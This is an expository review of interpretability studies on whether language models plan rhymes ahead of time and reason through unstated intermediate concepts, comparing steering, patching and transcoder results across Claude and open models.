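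The model probably uses newlines for more than rhymes. In several of their case studies, Lindsey and colleagues found important information stored on newlines, full stops and other punctuation. Features for harmful requests, for instance, are often active on the newlines between a user's message and the model's reply. They also cite other research showing that models store information about a text's sentiment on commas, and about a news headline's date on the full stop after it. Storing a rhyme on the newline may be part of a general tendency to store results at natural breaks in the text. That would help explain the location without weakening the evidence that the stored word affects the line's ending.

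The position test used a single poem. Jacopin also objects that the study reports the probability under the intervention without a baseline. This seems a minor problem, since "green" would be very unlikely after "like a starving", and the positions where steering did nothing serve as a rough comparison. Relying on one poem is more serious, because in another poem the model might store its candidate on the last word of the first line, or in several places at once, and this test couldn't detect that.

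### How "rabbit" led to "like"

The model could produce all of these results by preparing candidate rhymes early and using them only when it reaches the last word. To find out whether the planned word also shapes the rest of the line, Lindsey and colleagues built a second attribution graph, this time for the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In this graph, the same rabbit features on the newline activated a group of features for comparisons, which are normally active just before phrases such as "like a", and these features promoted "like". A representation of "rabbit" was already influencing the model's choice of words when it had four words left to write.

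The researchers then suppressed the rabbit features again and looked at what the model wrote in place of "like". The new wording suited "habit". Maar and colleagues quote one of the altered lines, "His hunger was a powerful habit", which differs from the original starting at the fourth word. The phrase "a powerful" makes sense before "habit" as a description of hunger, but would be strange before "rabbit". This change is the study's main evidence for backward planning because it comes before the model has written either rhyme word, and the shortlist explanation doesn't predict it.

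The original line is a weaker example of working back from a goal than the altered one. A reader who saw only "His hunger was like a starving" would probably guess "wolf" or "lion" before "rabbit", and a model might well fail to produce "rabbit" in Maar and colleagues' test, which hides the first line. The comparison calls for an animal, but not specifically a rabbit. That is enough to meet Hanna and Ameisen's condition, and their own experiment with "accountant" and "an" had a similar limit, since "an" also fits many other nouns.

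The researchers then repeated their earlier interventions and had the model write the whole second line again, 500 times per experiment, to estimate the probability of each final word. The structure of the line changed along with its ending, so the new line usually led naturally to the new word. With 500 samples, an estimated probability falls within about four percentage points of the true value 95% of the time. The estimates are therefore fairly precise for this couplet, but taking many samples of one couplet doesn't show how others would turn out.

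The two kinds of planning are hard to separate in these rewritten lines. A feature for "habit" might directly raise the probability of "habit" at the end, or lead the model to write "a powerful", after which "habit" is a likely word anyway. The tests on the last word and on "like" cover these two routes separately, while the rewritten lines show that both can work together to produce a whole line that reads as if it were written with the new ending in mind.

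### Twenty-five other poems

The only results that extend well beyond the carrot couplet come from a random sample of 25 poems, in which Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" and "green". The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For a poem that opened with the moon's "gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The new lines no longer rhyme, but they make sense, and the words before the ending prepare for it, since "green" suits a meadow and "lone white" needs a noun after it.

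Seventy percent of 25 isn't a whole number, so the figure probably covers 50 cases, one for each word in each poem, of which 35 succeeded. If those cases were independent, the true success rate could be from about 56% to 81%. Even 56% is far above the rate expected without the injection, because ordinary couplets about moonlight or rain very rarely end in "rabbit".

The published lines also give some evidence of how "rabbit" affects the words before it. Three of the four lines that the model wrote with "rabbit" injected contain "like a", as in the original couplet, although none of the unmodified lines does. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the model wrote "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". This suggests that the link from rabbit features to comparisons operates in other poems too, but that it is rather crude, since rabbits don't chat. A writer who had worked out how to get from a chatbot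 to a rabbit would probably have found a better comparison. Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples from their successes, so the proportion may not hold for the rest.

One of the four lines, about rain, ends in "a timid hare" instead of a rabbit. The injected feature evidently carries some of the meaning of "rabbit" and not only its spelling. The injected concept still controlled the end of the line, but the line doesn't end with the injected word, which leaves some doubt about exactly which cases the 70% includes.

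Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. For the other half, they suggest that the transcoder may not have had features for the words the model was planning, or that the model may not always plan. The injection test doesn't show how often the model plans on its own, because the researchers supplied the word and the test would work equally well in a poem where the model had planned nothing.

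Both reasons are plausible. The transcoder misses part of the model's activity, and it might lack a feature for a rare rhyme word. Some couplets also have so many possible rhymes that a model could do well enough without preparing one. The true rate of planning could be higher than "about half" if the transcoder missed some plans, or lower if some of the features were active without affecting the line, so the figure is not an estimate of how often Claude 3.5 Haiku plans.

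The carrot couplet is also one of the successes of a method that gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, so a typical couplet could have a much messier circuit. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs. The poetry results show that at least one model has, at least once, represented a rhyme at the start of a line and used that representation to write the rhyme and some of the words leading up to it.

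Outside researchers can't check even this claim directly, because neither the model's internal activity nor the transcoder is public. Maar and colleagues conclude that nobody can independently reproduce the findings, which they describe as a small number of persuasive examples from one closed model. Researchers can copy the method on an open model, but training a cross-layer transcoder for a model of modest size takes days on a high-end graphics processor. Other groups have therefore tested the same idea on open models, often with simpler tools.

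## Rhyme planning in other models: where the results agree and conflict

In nearly every open model tested so far, changing the activity on the last word of a couplet's first line changes the rhyme at the end of the second. Researchers disagree about whether this shows planning, and about how many models also use the newline, the position that mattered in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group calls implicit planning universal, while another gave a small Google model the carrot couplet used with Haiku and concluded that the model improvised.

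### Steering 23 models toward a new rhyme

Maar and colleagues designed a test that is easy to repeat on many models. They chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "light", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They then built steering vectors to shift a model from one family to another, using 85 lines per family and the same method as for the questions about eyes and hearts. They added the vector at a single token of a new first line, either the last word or the newline after it, and let the model write the second line.

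Steering on the last word worked in all 23 models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. The words before the rhyme changed too. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering. When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues tested whether such a line leads to its rhyme by deleting the first line and the final word and having the model fill the gap. In every model, the new word belonged to the right rhyme family more often than chance, which they estimated from how often it fell into one of the other families. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme family about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. The scores generally rose with model size and instruction tuning, the extra training that turns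 a text predictor into an assistant. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism.

### Does changing the last word reveal a plan?

An improvising model would also respond to this steering, because the steering changes the word it has to rhyme with. Ma and Rui therefore describe models that respond only to steering at the last word as conditioning on that word throughout the line.

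The argument for planning depends on the words in between. A model that only improvised would write "Soaring above where true joy will" whatever the rhyme, and only then choose an ending. The steered models' wording changed before that point, and their new lines led to the new rhyme even without the first line to copy from. This is good evidence against pure improvisation, but it doesn't show how far ahead the models prepared.

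Part of the effect may also come from meaning. "Light", "night" and "bright" are related in meaning as well as sound, so a vector pointing toward "-ight" could make the model write about light, and a line about light will often end in "light" even without rhyme planning. Averaging over 85 lines removes the topics of individual lines but not a theme shared by the rhyme family. Meaning can't explain the whole effect, because a family such as "-ip" has no obvious theme.

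The larger problem is that the regeneration test doesn't show how early a model settles on a rhyme. A model that settled on "night" just before writing "in the" would pass, although it had written most of the line without preparing for the ending. Maar and colleagues found a mechanism in Gemma 2 9B that mostly acts late. It depends on two attention heads, units within a layer's attention part that each carry information from particular earlier positions. At every token of the second line, both heads draw on the last word of the first line and the newline after it, but they contribute much to the choice of word only at certain points, usually towards the end.

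To measure how much these heads matter, Maar and colleagues took four couplets and stopped at a point where steering changed the next word. They ran the model without steering but gave the two heads the activity they have under steering. The share of the steering effect that this recovers is

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{unsteered}}}{d_{\text{steered}} - d_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

where $d$ is how strongly the model prefers the steered continuation to the original one, measured in the raw scores from which it computes probabilities. After "And stood for years, enduring", for example, the model normally continued with "every trick", and with "sun and rain" when steered toward "-ain". Steering moved $d$ from −2.6 to 5.48, and the two heads alone moved it to 4.61, which is 89% of the way. Across the four couplets, they recovered between 59% and 93%.

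Hanna and Ameisen found a similar late step in Qwen-3, using transcoders and attribution graphs. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model write the second lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. One of its couplets was "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of preparing the rhyme when it began the second line. Partway through, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. This carried the sound of "stayed" into the second line, where it remained active until the model wrote "laid".

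In this circuit, the model retrieves the rhyme sound before producing the final word, but long after the line has begun. To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fairly high rate given how often they rhymed at all. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning.

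The test for backward planning was mostly negative. If a steered model had built its line around the new rhyme, the words of that line should make it easier to end on that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and steered lines, then had the steered models complete each one. The models produced the new rhyme equally often from both lines. When Hanna and Ameisen turned the steering off but kept the words written under it, the models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

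This seems to contradict the regeneration test. The difference in models can't fully explain the conflict, because Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3. The more likely reason is that Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in the prompt. With "stayed" still in the prompt, a model can rhyme with it after almost any wording, which would hide a weak influence from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test can detect such an influence, but a model can also pass it with very little preparation.

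Together, the two tests suggest that in most of these models the rhyme shapes only the last few words of a line. Hanna and Ameisen found other signs of this. A minority of Qwen-3 14B's circuits contained features for a specific word, such as "night", that were active before the model wrote "in the night". When they injected such features into children's stories, larger models more often produced a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Some models may prepare for the rhyme earlier. Maar and colleagues show that steering changed the most likely second word of one Gemma 3 27B line, which began with "Now", from "it" to "all".

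### Which models use the newline

An effect at the newline would be better evidence of a plan than one at the last word, because the newline has no sound of its own. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced newline effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and even there it was slightly weaker than the effect at the last word. They suspect that some information bypasses the newline, since later tokens can attend to the last word directly.

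One observation from Gemma 2 9B suggests that the newline doesn't simply echo the word before it. Maar and colleagues found a feature that is active on words rhyming with "night" and also on the newline after the first line of a couplet. It wasn't active on the newline after the second line, although that line also ended in "-ight". An echo should appear on both newlines, but information for a coming rhyme is needed only on the first. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was no more active on newlines after "-ight" words than after other words, and steering at the newline didn't work in that model.

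Ma and Rui compared 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from activity at either the newline or the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the newline probe's advantage grew from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The largest Qwen and Llama models also showed a clear advantage, but most of the smaller ones didn't.

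They then patched the newline, and separately the last word, with activity from a run on a different first line. The lines in each of their five pairs differed only in the last word, and those two words were near-synonyms, as in "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". This largely removes the problem of meaning, because both lines are about the same thing. In one example, patching the last word changed the second line to "and hoped that someone would appear".

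In Gemma 3 27B, patching the newline produced the other line's rhyme in up to 63% of samples, depending on the layer. Around layer 30 of 62, patching the last word stopped working and patching the newline began to work, so the model had evidently moved the information from the last word to the newline. In every other model, patching the newline had little or no effect. When Ma and Rui patched the newline at all layers at once, they changed the rhyme in 67% of samples from Gemma 3 27B, 1% from Qwen3 32B and 2% from Llama 3.1 70B. Patching the last word changed it in about three quarters of samples from Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. These two models apparently did not use the information that the probes had found at the newline.

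Five attention heads in Gemma 3 27B carry most of the rhyme information from the last word of the line to the newline. Ma and Rui ran the "fright" line with only the last word's activity changed and recorded these heads' outputs at the newline. They then inserted only those outputs into an unmodified run. The rhyme changed in 57% of samples, which is 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the newline. Randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect. All these figures are rough because they come from five pairs of lines, and the success rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90% at the best layer.

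Gemma 3 27B can also rhyme without using the newline. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to either the newline or the last word alone, the model still rhymed and prepared its lines well. Blocking both ruined the rhyme. The model did best with both available, so the newline appears to be its main source in the later layers but not its only one.

Ma and Rui counted rhymes, so the response they found at the newline might reflect a plan to rhyme with "fear" rather than a plan to write "appear". Maar and colleagues tried steering at the newline towards individual words, either "light" or "night" after a line ending in "tight". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller effect than they got by steering towards whole rhyme families. In Haiku, by contrast, the features at the newline represented specific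 words.

Maar and colleagues point out that the Haiku study didn't analyse activity on the last word of the first line. This is slightly unfair, since the Haiku graph starts from sound features at that position. But when Lindsey and colleagues steered at one position at a time, they injected a word rather than a sound, so Haiku might well respond to a new sound at the last word just as the open models do.

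### Small models and a corrected replication

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The model generated "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that pointed to a later word in the line. Suppressing such a feature also had to change the next token, change at least one word between that token and the later word, and remove the later word from the line. No feature met all these conditions at any point in the line.

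The circuit for "habit" instead resembled the improvisation that Anthropic's researchers had expected to find in Haiku. One group of features represented sounds such as "et", and another represented compulsion, as in "had to grab". The two groups combined only at the last word, where "habit" fits both. The line also looks improvised, since few people would write "crunchy" to lead up to "habit".

The same procedure did find planning when Gemma 2 2B wrote code. In one program to sort a list by the second item in each entry, features for a later "1" helped the model choose a comma. Suppressing them made it close the bracket instead, and the "1" never appeared. The test can therefore give a positive result in this model, which makes the negative result on the couplet more informative. However, the last condition is easy to meet in such a case, because closing the bracket leaves no place for the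 "1". The negative result also covers only one poem, and a model that prepared a sound without choosing a word could easily fail the test.

Another study of the same small model at first seemed to reproduce the Haiku result. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported that steering Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B toward a new rhyme word worked at just one position, as in Haiku. Jacopin added a correction in July 2026. The position he had called the planning site was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word, and further tests had shown that the newline had no effect. He had reproduced the finding that a single position matters, but not that it comes before the line, which is what made the Haiku result evidence of planning.

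Jacopin published the further tests in September 2026. He made seven test cases by pairing four open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, with several publicly available cross-layer transcoders. Steering worked best at the final token of the prompt in six cases, and one token earlier in the other. The effect was large enough to change what the model wrote in only two cases. Random features also had their largest effect at the final token, though that effect was much weaker, so part of the pattern reflects how close this token is to the output.

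These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, which left the models nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ended the prompts at the newline before the last line, steered the models there, and had them write the whole line. When he injected "around" into Gemma 2 2B, the word opened the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme usually didn't change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about" in the line before. In Haiku, by contrast, injecting "green" at the newline changed the end of the line.

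Steering raised the number of lines ending in a rhyme for "around" from 21 to 38, but this is at most weak evidence of planning because many of these lines merely repeated the injected word. When Jacopin excluded lines in which "around" appeared before the end, the count was 20 without steering and 4 with it. He decided on this recount after seeing the data, so it is less reliable than a planned analysis, but even the original rise was small.

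Jacopin found the transcoder features used in all of this steering by looking for ones that promote particular words, so he would have missed any that represent a planned word without directly promoting it. His last test used activation patching, which avoids this problem. He wrote pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, then copied all the activity at the newline from one poem into the other while Gemma 2 2B wrote the fourth line. The line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance.

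The activity at the newline differed between the paired poems, so it carried some information about the third line's last word. But the model didn't use it for the rhyme, as Ma and Rui also found in much larger models. The test was limited because Gemma 2 2B rhymed in only 28% of its lines without patching, so even a perfect transfer might have changed no more than about 350 of them. The observed increase of seven is far below that. The result covers one model, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems to be included. It also concerns only the newline, so it is compatible with the model reading the rhyme from the last word.

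### The carrot couplet in a larger Claude model

The only published test on a more capable Claude model uses a different tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns internal activity into a written description, and the second turns the description back into activity. The training rewards descriptions that let the second copy reconstruct the original activity accurately.

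The researchers applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 at the newline of the carrot couplet, and the description mentioned "rabbit" and "habit" as likely endings. Such descriptions can include false details, so they tested this one by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity, and used the difference to steer the model at the newline only. The model's line changed from "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

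The steering succeeded only about half the time and produced some odd lines, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may not stay intact when converted to text and back. Opus 4.6 might also have seen the couplet before. Its original second line matches Haiku's word for word, and that line had been online since March 2025. The model's internal activity would still have to produce a memorised line, but preparing a familiar ending is much easier than composing a new one.

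This result is therefore weaker than the one for Haiku, which included 25 other poems. It still suggests that the newline matters in more than one Claude model, although both studies come from Anthropic.

### Size, tools and definitions

| Study | Models | Method | Where changing activity changed the rhyme | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Transcoder features | Newline | Forward and backward planning |
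| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Edited descriptions | Newline, about half the time | Planning in one couplet |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1–32 billion parameters | Averaged steering vectors | Last word in all; newline mainly in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Planning in all |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6–70 billion | Probes and patching | Last word in all but the smallest; newline only in Gemma 3 27B | Separate planning site in one model |
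| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6–14 billion | Transcoder features | End of first line, in larger models | Forward planning, little backward |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Sparse features | Just before the rhyme word | Improvisation |
| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6–2.6 billion | Transcoder features and patching | Just before the rhyme word | No plan found at the newline |

Model size explains part of this. The smallest models rhyme poorly and show no effect at the newline, and several measures of preparation improve with size within a family. But size alone doesn't predict which models use the newline. Gemma 2 9B does, while Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B don't. Jacopin also found slightly stronger steering effects in Qwen3 0.6B than in Qwen3 1.7B, although all were too small to change the text.

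We can't tell from Haiku whether model size explains the difference, because Anthropic hasn't published its size. Jacopin describes his own models as two to three orders of magnitude smaller than Haiku, which, taken literally, would put Haiku between about 60 billion and more than two trillion parameters. We therefore don't know whether it is larger than the biggest Llama model that Ma and Rui tested. If it is, there might be a size above which most models use the newline; otherwise the difference must come from something else, such as training.

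The results also depend on the choice of tool. In his earlier paper, Jacopin tried six methods that work without transcoders on Gemma 2 2B, including steering with averaged differences, and none of them redirected the rhyme. Maar and colleagues succeeded in 23 models with a version of steering with averaged differences. Jacopin later found that his results with transcoders could vary by several orders of magnitude depending on which transcoder he used or which single feature he injected. Failing to steer a rhyme is therefore weak evidence that the model has no rhyme plan.

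Missing features can't explain the negative results at the newline, though, because patching replaces all the activity at that position, whatever form a plan takes. It revealed almost nothing there in Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. Patching could still miss a plan spread over several positions, since changing one of them wouldn't be enough. A plan could also be at the last word, where patching does work but can't distinguish a plan from a record of the word just read. Jacopin therefore says only that he did not recover a plan at the newline, not that his models have none.

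The sharpest disagreement, over whether planning is universal or models improvise, comes mostly from different definitions of planning. Maar and colleagues count a model as planning if it represents the sound of the coming rhyme and this makes the words before the rhyme more suitable. Nainani and colleagues require a representation of the particular word, active early enough to change the next token as well as the ending. A model that keeps the sound of "grab it" available and adjusts its last phrase to fit would be planning under the first definition and improvising under the second. The experiments on small models are consistent with their working this way.

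Ma and Rui tested Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the same method and standard, so differing definitions don't explain why only Gemma uses the newline. The difference also doesn't show that Llama plans less. A model could read the rhyme from the last word of the first line at every step and still build the whole second line around it, and patching only the newline wouldn't reveal this. The experiment can't show which model prepares its lines better, because Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme and their prompts supplied the first few words of the second line.

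Training may account for some of the remaining differences. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage models to plan backward. In ordinary training, a model always receives the correct earlier words, even where it would have chosen words that were hard to continue well. A model trained on text it has written itself has to continue from its own earlier words, so it might learn to choose words that prepare better for later ones. Nobody has yet tested this on couplets by comparing models that differ only in whether they were trained on their own text.

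## Reasoning through an intermediate concept the model never writes

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas is an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Someone taking the intentional stance would expect a language model to write "Austin", because it has evidently learned both facts and should be able to combine them.

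The model could also write "Austin" because it has memorised a link between the question and the answer, without using Texas. Its training text may have contained this very question, or enough sentences mentioning Dallas, capitals and Austin together to form the link. A model that combines facts, by contrast, can answer for any city whose state it knows, including cities nobody has asked about in this way. It would also respond better to corrections. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, point out that if models recall combined facts whole, editing the basic facts will never be enough. If Texas moved its capital to Houston and a developer edited only that fact, a model with a memorised link would still answer "Austin" to the question about Dallas.

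Evidence for an intermediate concept has to come from inside the model because the model never writes the concept. With a planned rhyme, an experimenter can at least check whether the model eventually wrote it.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku finish the sentence about Dallas and built an attribution graph for its answer, "Austin". After they had grouped the features by hand, the main influences were these:

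- Features for Dallas activated features for Texas.
- Features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital of some kind, labelled "say a capital".
- The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together activated features for saying "Austin".

The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to "say Austin" that bypassed Texas. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore seems to combine two facts and use a memorised link at the same time to reach the answer. The graph alone can't show whether the model depends on the path through Texas.

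Lindsey and colleagues first tested the graph by suppressing each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with words that weren't capitals. These results show that the model handles the place and the type of answer separately. But they aren't evidence against a memorised link, because removing Dallas would remove "Austin" whichever path the model used.

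The next test does distinguish reasoning through Texas from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues traced a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found a graph of the same shape that ran through California to Sacramento. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". A model with only the memorised link would still have answered "Austin". Because the model named California's capital rather than a better-known Californian city, the California features must have combined with the prompt's request for a capital.

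The swap doesn't show how much the normal answer depends on Texas because, as with the injected rhymes, strong steering could overwhelm a shortcut that normally contributes a lot. Swaps that replaced Texas with somewhere other than a US state also needed a stronger injection than those that used another state. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such places fit less naturally into the circuit, which would make it less general than a person's ability to look up the capital of anywhere.

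### The same question in an open model

Researchers outside Anthropic have repeated the experiment. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, which avoids the errors a transcoder introduces.

Their method identified 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that match the ones in Haiku: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Arora and colleagues call the match striking, but it is somewhat less so because they chose the 23 by hand and already knew the Haiku circuit. Some of the labels are also loose. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various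 places in Texas, so the boundary between the Dallas and Texas groups depends partly on how they sorted the neurons.

The steering results are better evidence. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer to one that fit the group's label. For example, with the Texas neurons suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin. Arora and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each group, so the results show each group's effect at its best setting.

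They also tested a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about state capitals. Changing only this neuron's activity made the model answer most of them with the state instead of the capital. On the Dallas question, this would mean writing "Texas", the step the model normally leaves unwritten. The model clearly has the intermediate concept available when it answers, but this test doesn't show that "Austin" depends on it, since a model could identify the state and still get the capital from a memorised link.

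### Singers' mothers and performers' spouses

One question about Dallas is weak evidence of how often models reason this way. Researchers had already tried to measure this in 2024 by testing models that are now old on tens of thousands of questions. Researchers call such questions "two-hop" because the model has to go from one fact to another.

Yang and colleagues collected 45,595 prompts of 52 kinds, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The intermediate concept here is Stevie Wonder, whose mother was called Lula. They used three LLaMA-2 models from Meta, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To measure how strongly a model recalled the singer, they took its activity at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into word probabilities, as if the model had already reached its last layer:

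$$\text{EntRec}_\ell = \log\, \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{Norm}(x_\ell)\big)_{e}$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the activity after layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final activity into word scores, and $e$ is the first token of the singer's name. A higher score means stronger recall.

Changing the song in the prompt from "Thriller" to "Superstition" raised the score for Stevie Wonder. Changes of this kind raised the relevant score in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Yang and colleagues then raised the score artificially and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did so in 60% of cases. Both tests succeeded together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

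That last figure adds little to the other two, because both tests would succeed in about 42% of cases (70% of 60%) if their results were independent. Success rates also varied widely between kinds of question. For up to 23% of the kinds, both tests succeeded more than 80% of the time. Larger models were better at recalling the intermediate concept but no better at using it. Yang and colleagues think their figures may be too low, because a model could spread the computation over more layers and positions than they examined.

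In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied why models fail on questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" when they know that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. They tested six open models with up to 70 billion parameters. To exclude memorised links, they discarded any question that a model could answer with part of the question missing. For example, a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may simply associate her with the song.

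Biran and colleagues looked for the intermediate concept by copying the activity at the end of "the performer of Imagine" into an unrelated prompt designed to make the model name and describe whatever the activity represents. This recovered the right name in 41 to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. The name usually appeared in the early layers, and the final answer appeared at the end of the prompt some layers later. We would expect this order if the model found Lennon first and then used him to find Ono.

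In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, Biran and colleagues recovered the intermediate concept equally often whether the model's answer was right or wrong. But the concept first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was right, and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. They suggest that the model sometimes identifies Lennon too late. A model runs through its layers once per token, so it can't return to the layers that store facts about Lennon's marriage if they come before the layer where it identifies him. Lateness can't be the whole explanation, because in two of the six models the concept appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

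To test the idea, the researchers copied activity from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, so that the model could process it again through the layers in between. For up to 66% of the failed questions, some choice of layers produced the correct answer. They picked the best pair of layers for each question after seeing the results, so the figure is an upper limit on how many failures this method could repair, not the success rate of any single fix.

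Later papers have complicated this account. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tests the hypothesis that each step has its own place in the order of the layers, and considers what else could explain the results if it fails. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews the earlier findings and notes that higher layers often fail to use an intermediate concept even when the model has retrieved it correctly. Finding Stevie Wonder or John Lennon in a model's activity with a probe is therefore poor evidence that the model used that concept.

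### Facts about people who don't exist

Removing questions that a model can answer with part of the question missing doesn't exclude every memorised link, because the training text may still contain the complete question and its answer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) cite later work by Yang and others on this problem and conclude from it that memorisation explains much, but not all, of the success on real facts.

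Their own solution was to train four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on invented facts about 693 sets of fictional names. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to answer questions of this type. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts.

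On those 243 sets, the models recalled the separate facts perfectly and usually answered the combined question correctly if they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues could also measure the probability assigned to the right answer, which was about the same as for an answer taken at random from another question.

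This experiment also directly tested the idea that the second fact is in too early a layer. If the models stored facts at random depths, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be near 50%, not near chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into the middle ones, but accuracy stayed near chance. Training the model to represent the spouse at the appropriate point in the question didn't help either.

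The same models could combine two invented facts when both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. No training text contained that answer, so the model must have connected Kevin to Python and Python to its creator.

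This is perhaps the clearest behavioural evidence that models can reason through an intermediate concept, and it comes from the same paper as the clearest failure. Balesni and colleagues warn against generalising from either, because a success on real facts may come from memorisation, and a failure on invented facts may come from the artificial way the models learned them. Someone predicting from goals would have wrongly expected the models to find the birthplace of Russ's spouse, because the models knew every fact they needed and there was no sign in the question that they would fail.

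### Three steps without written working

Newer models do much better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) tests models on questions that combine real facts in ways unlikely to appear in any training text, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. Guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time.

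| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model was much better than chance at four steps. The result for Gemini 3 Pro is less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. The test counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the software reporting it. Claude Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

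Part of the difference between models may come from what they know. When the test used better-known facts, Opus 4 rose to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro fell to 53%. The post suggests, with low confidence, that one reason is that Gemini is better at recalling obscure award winners.

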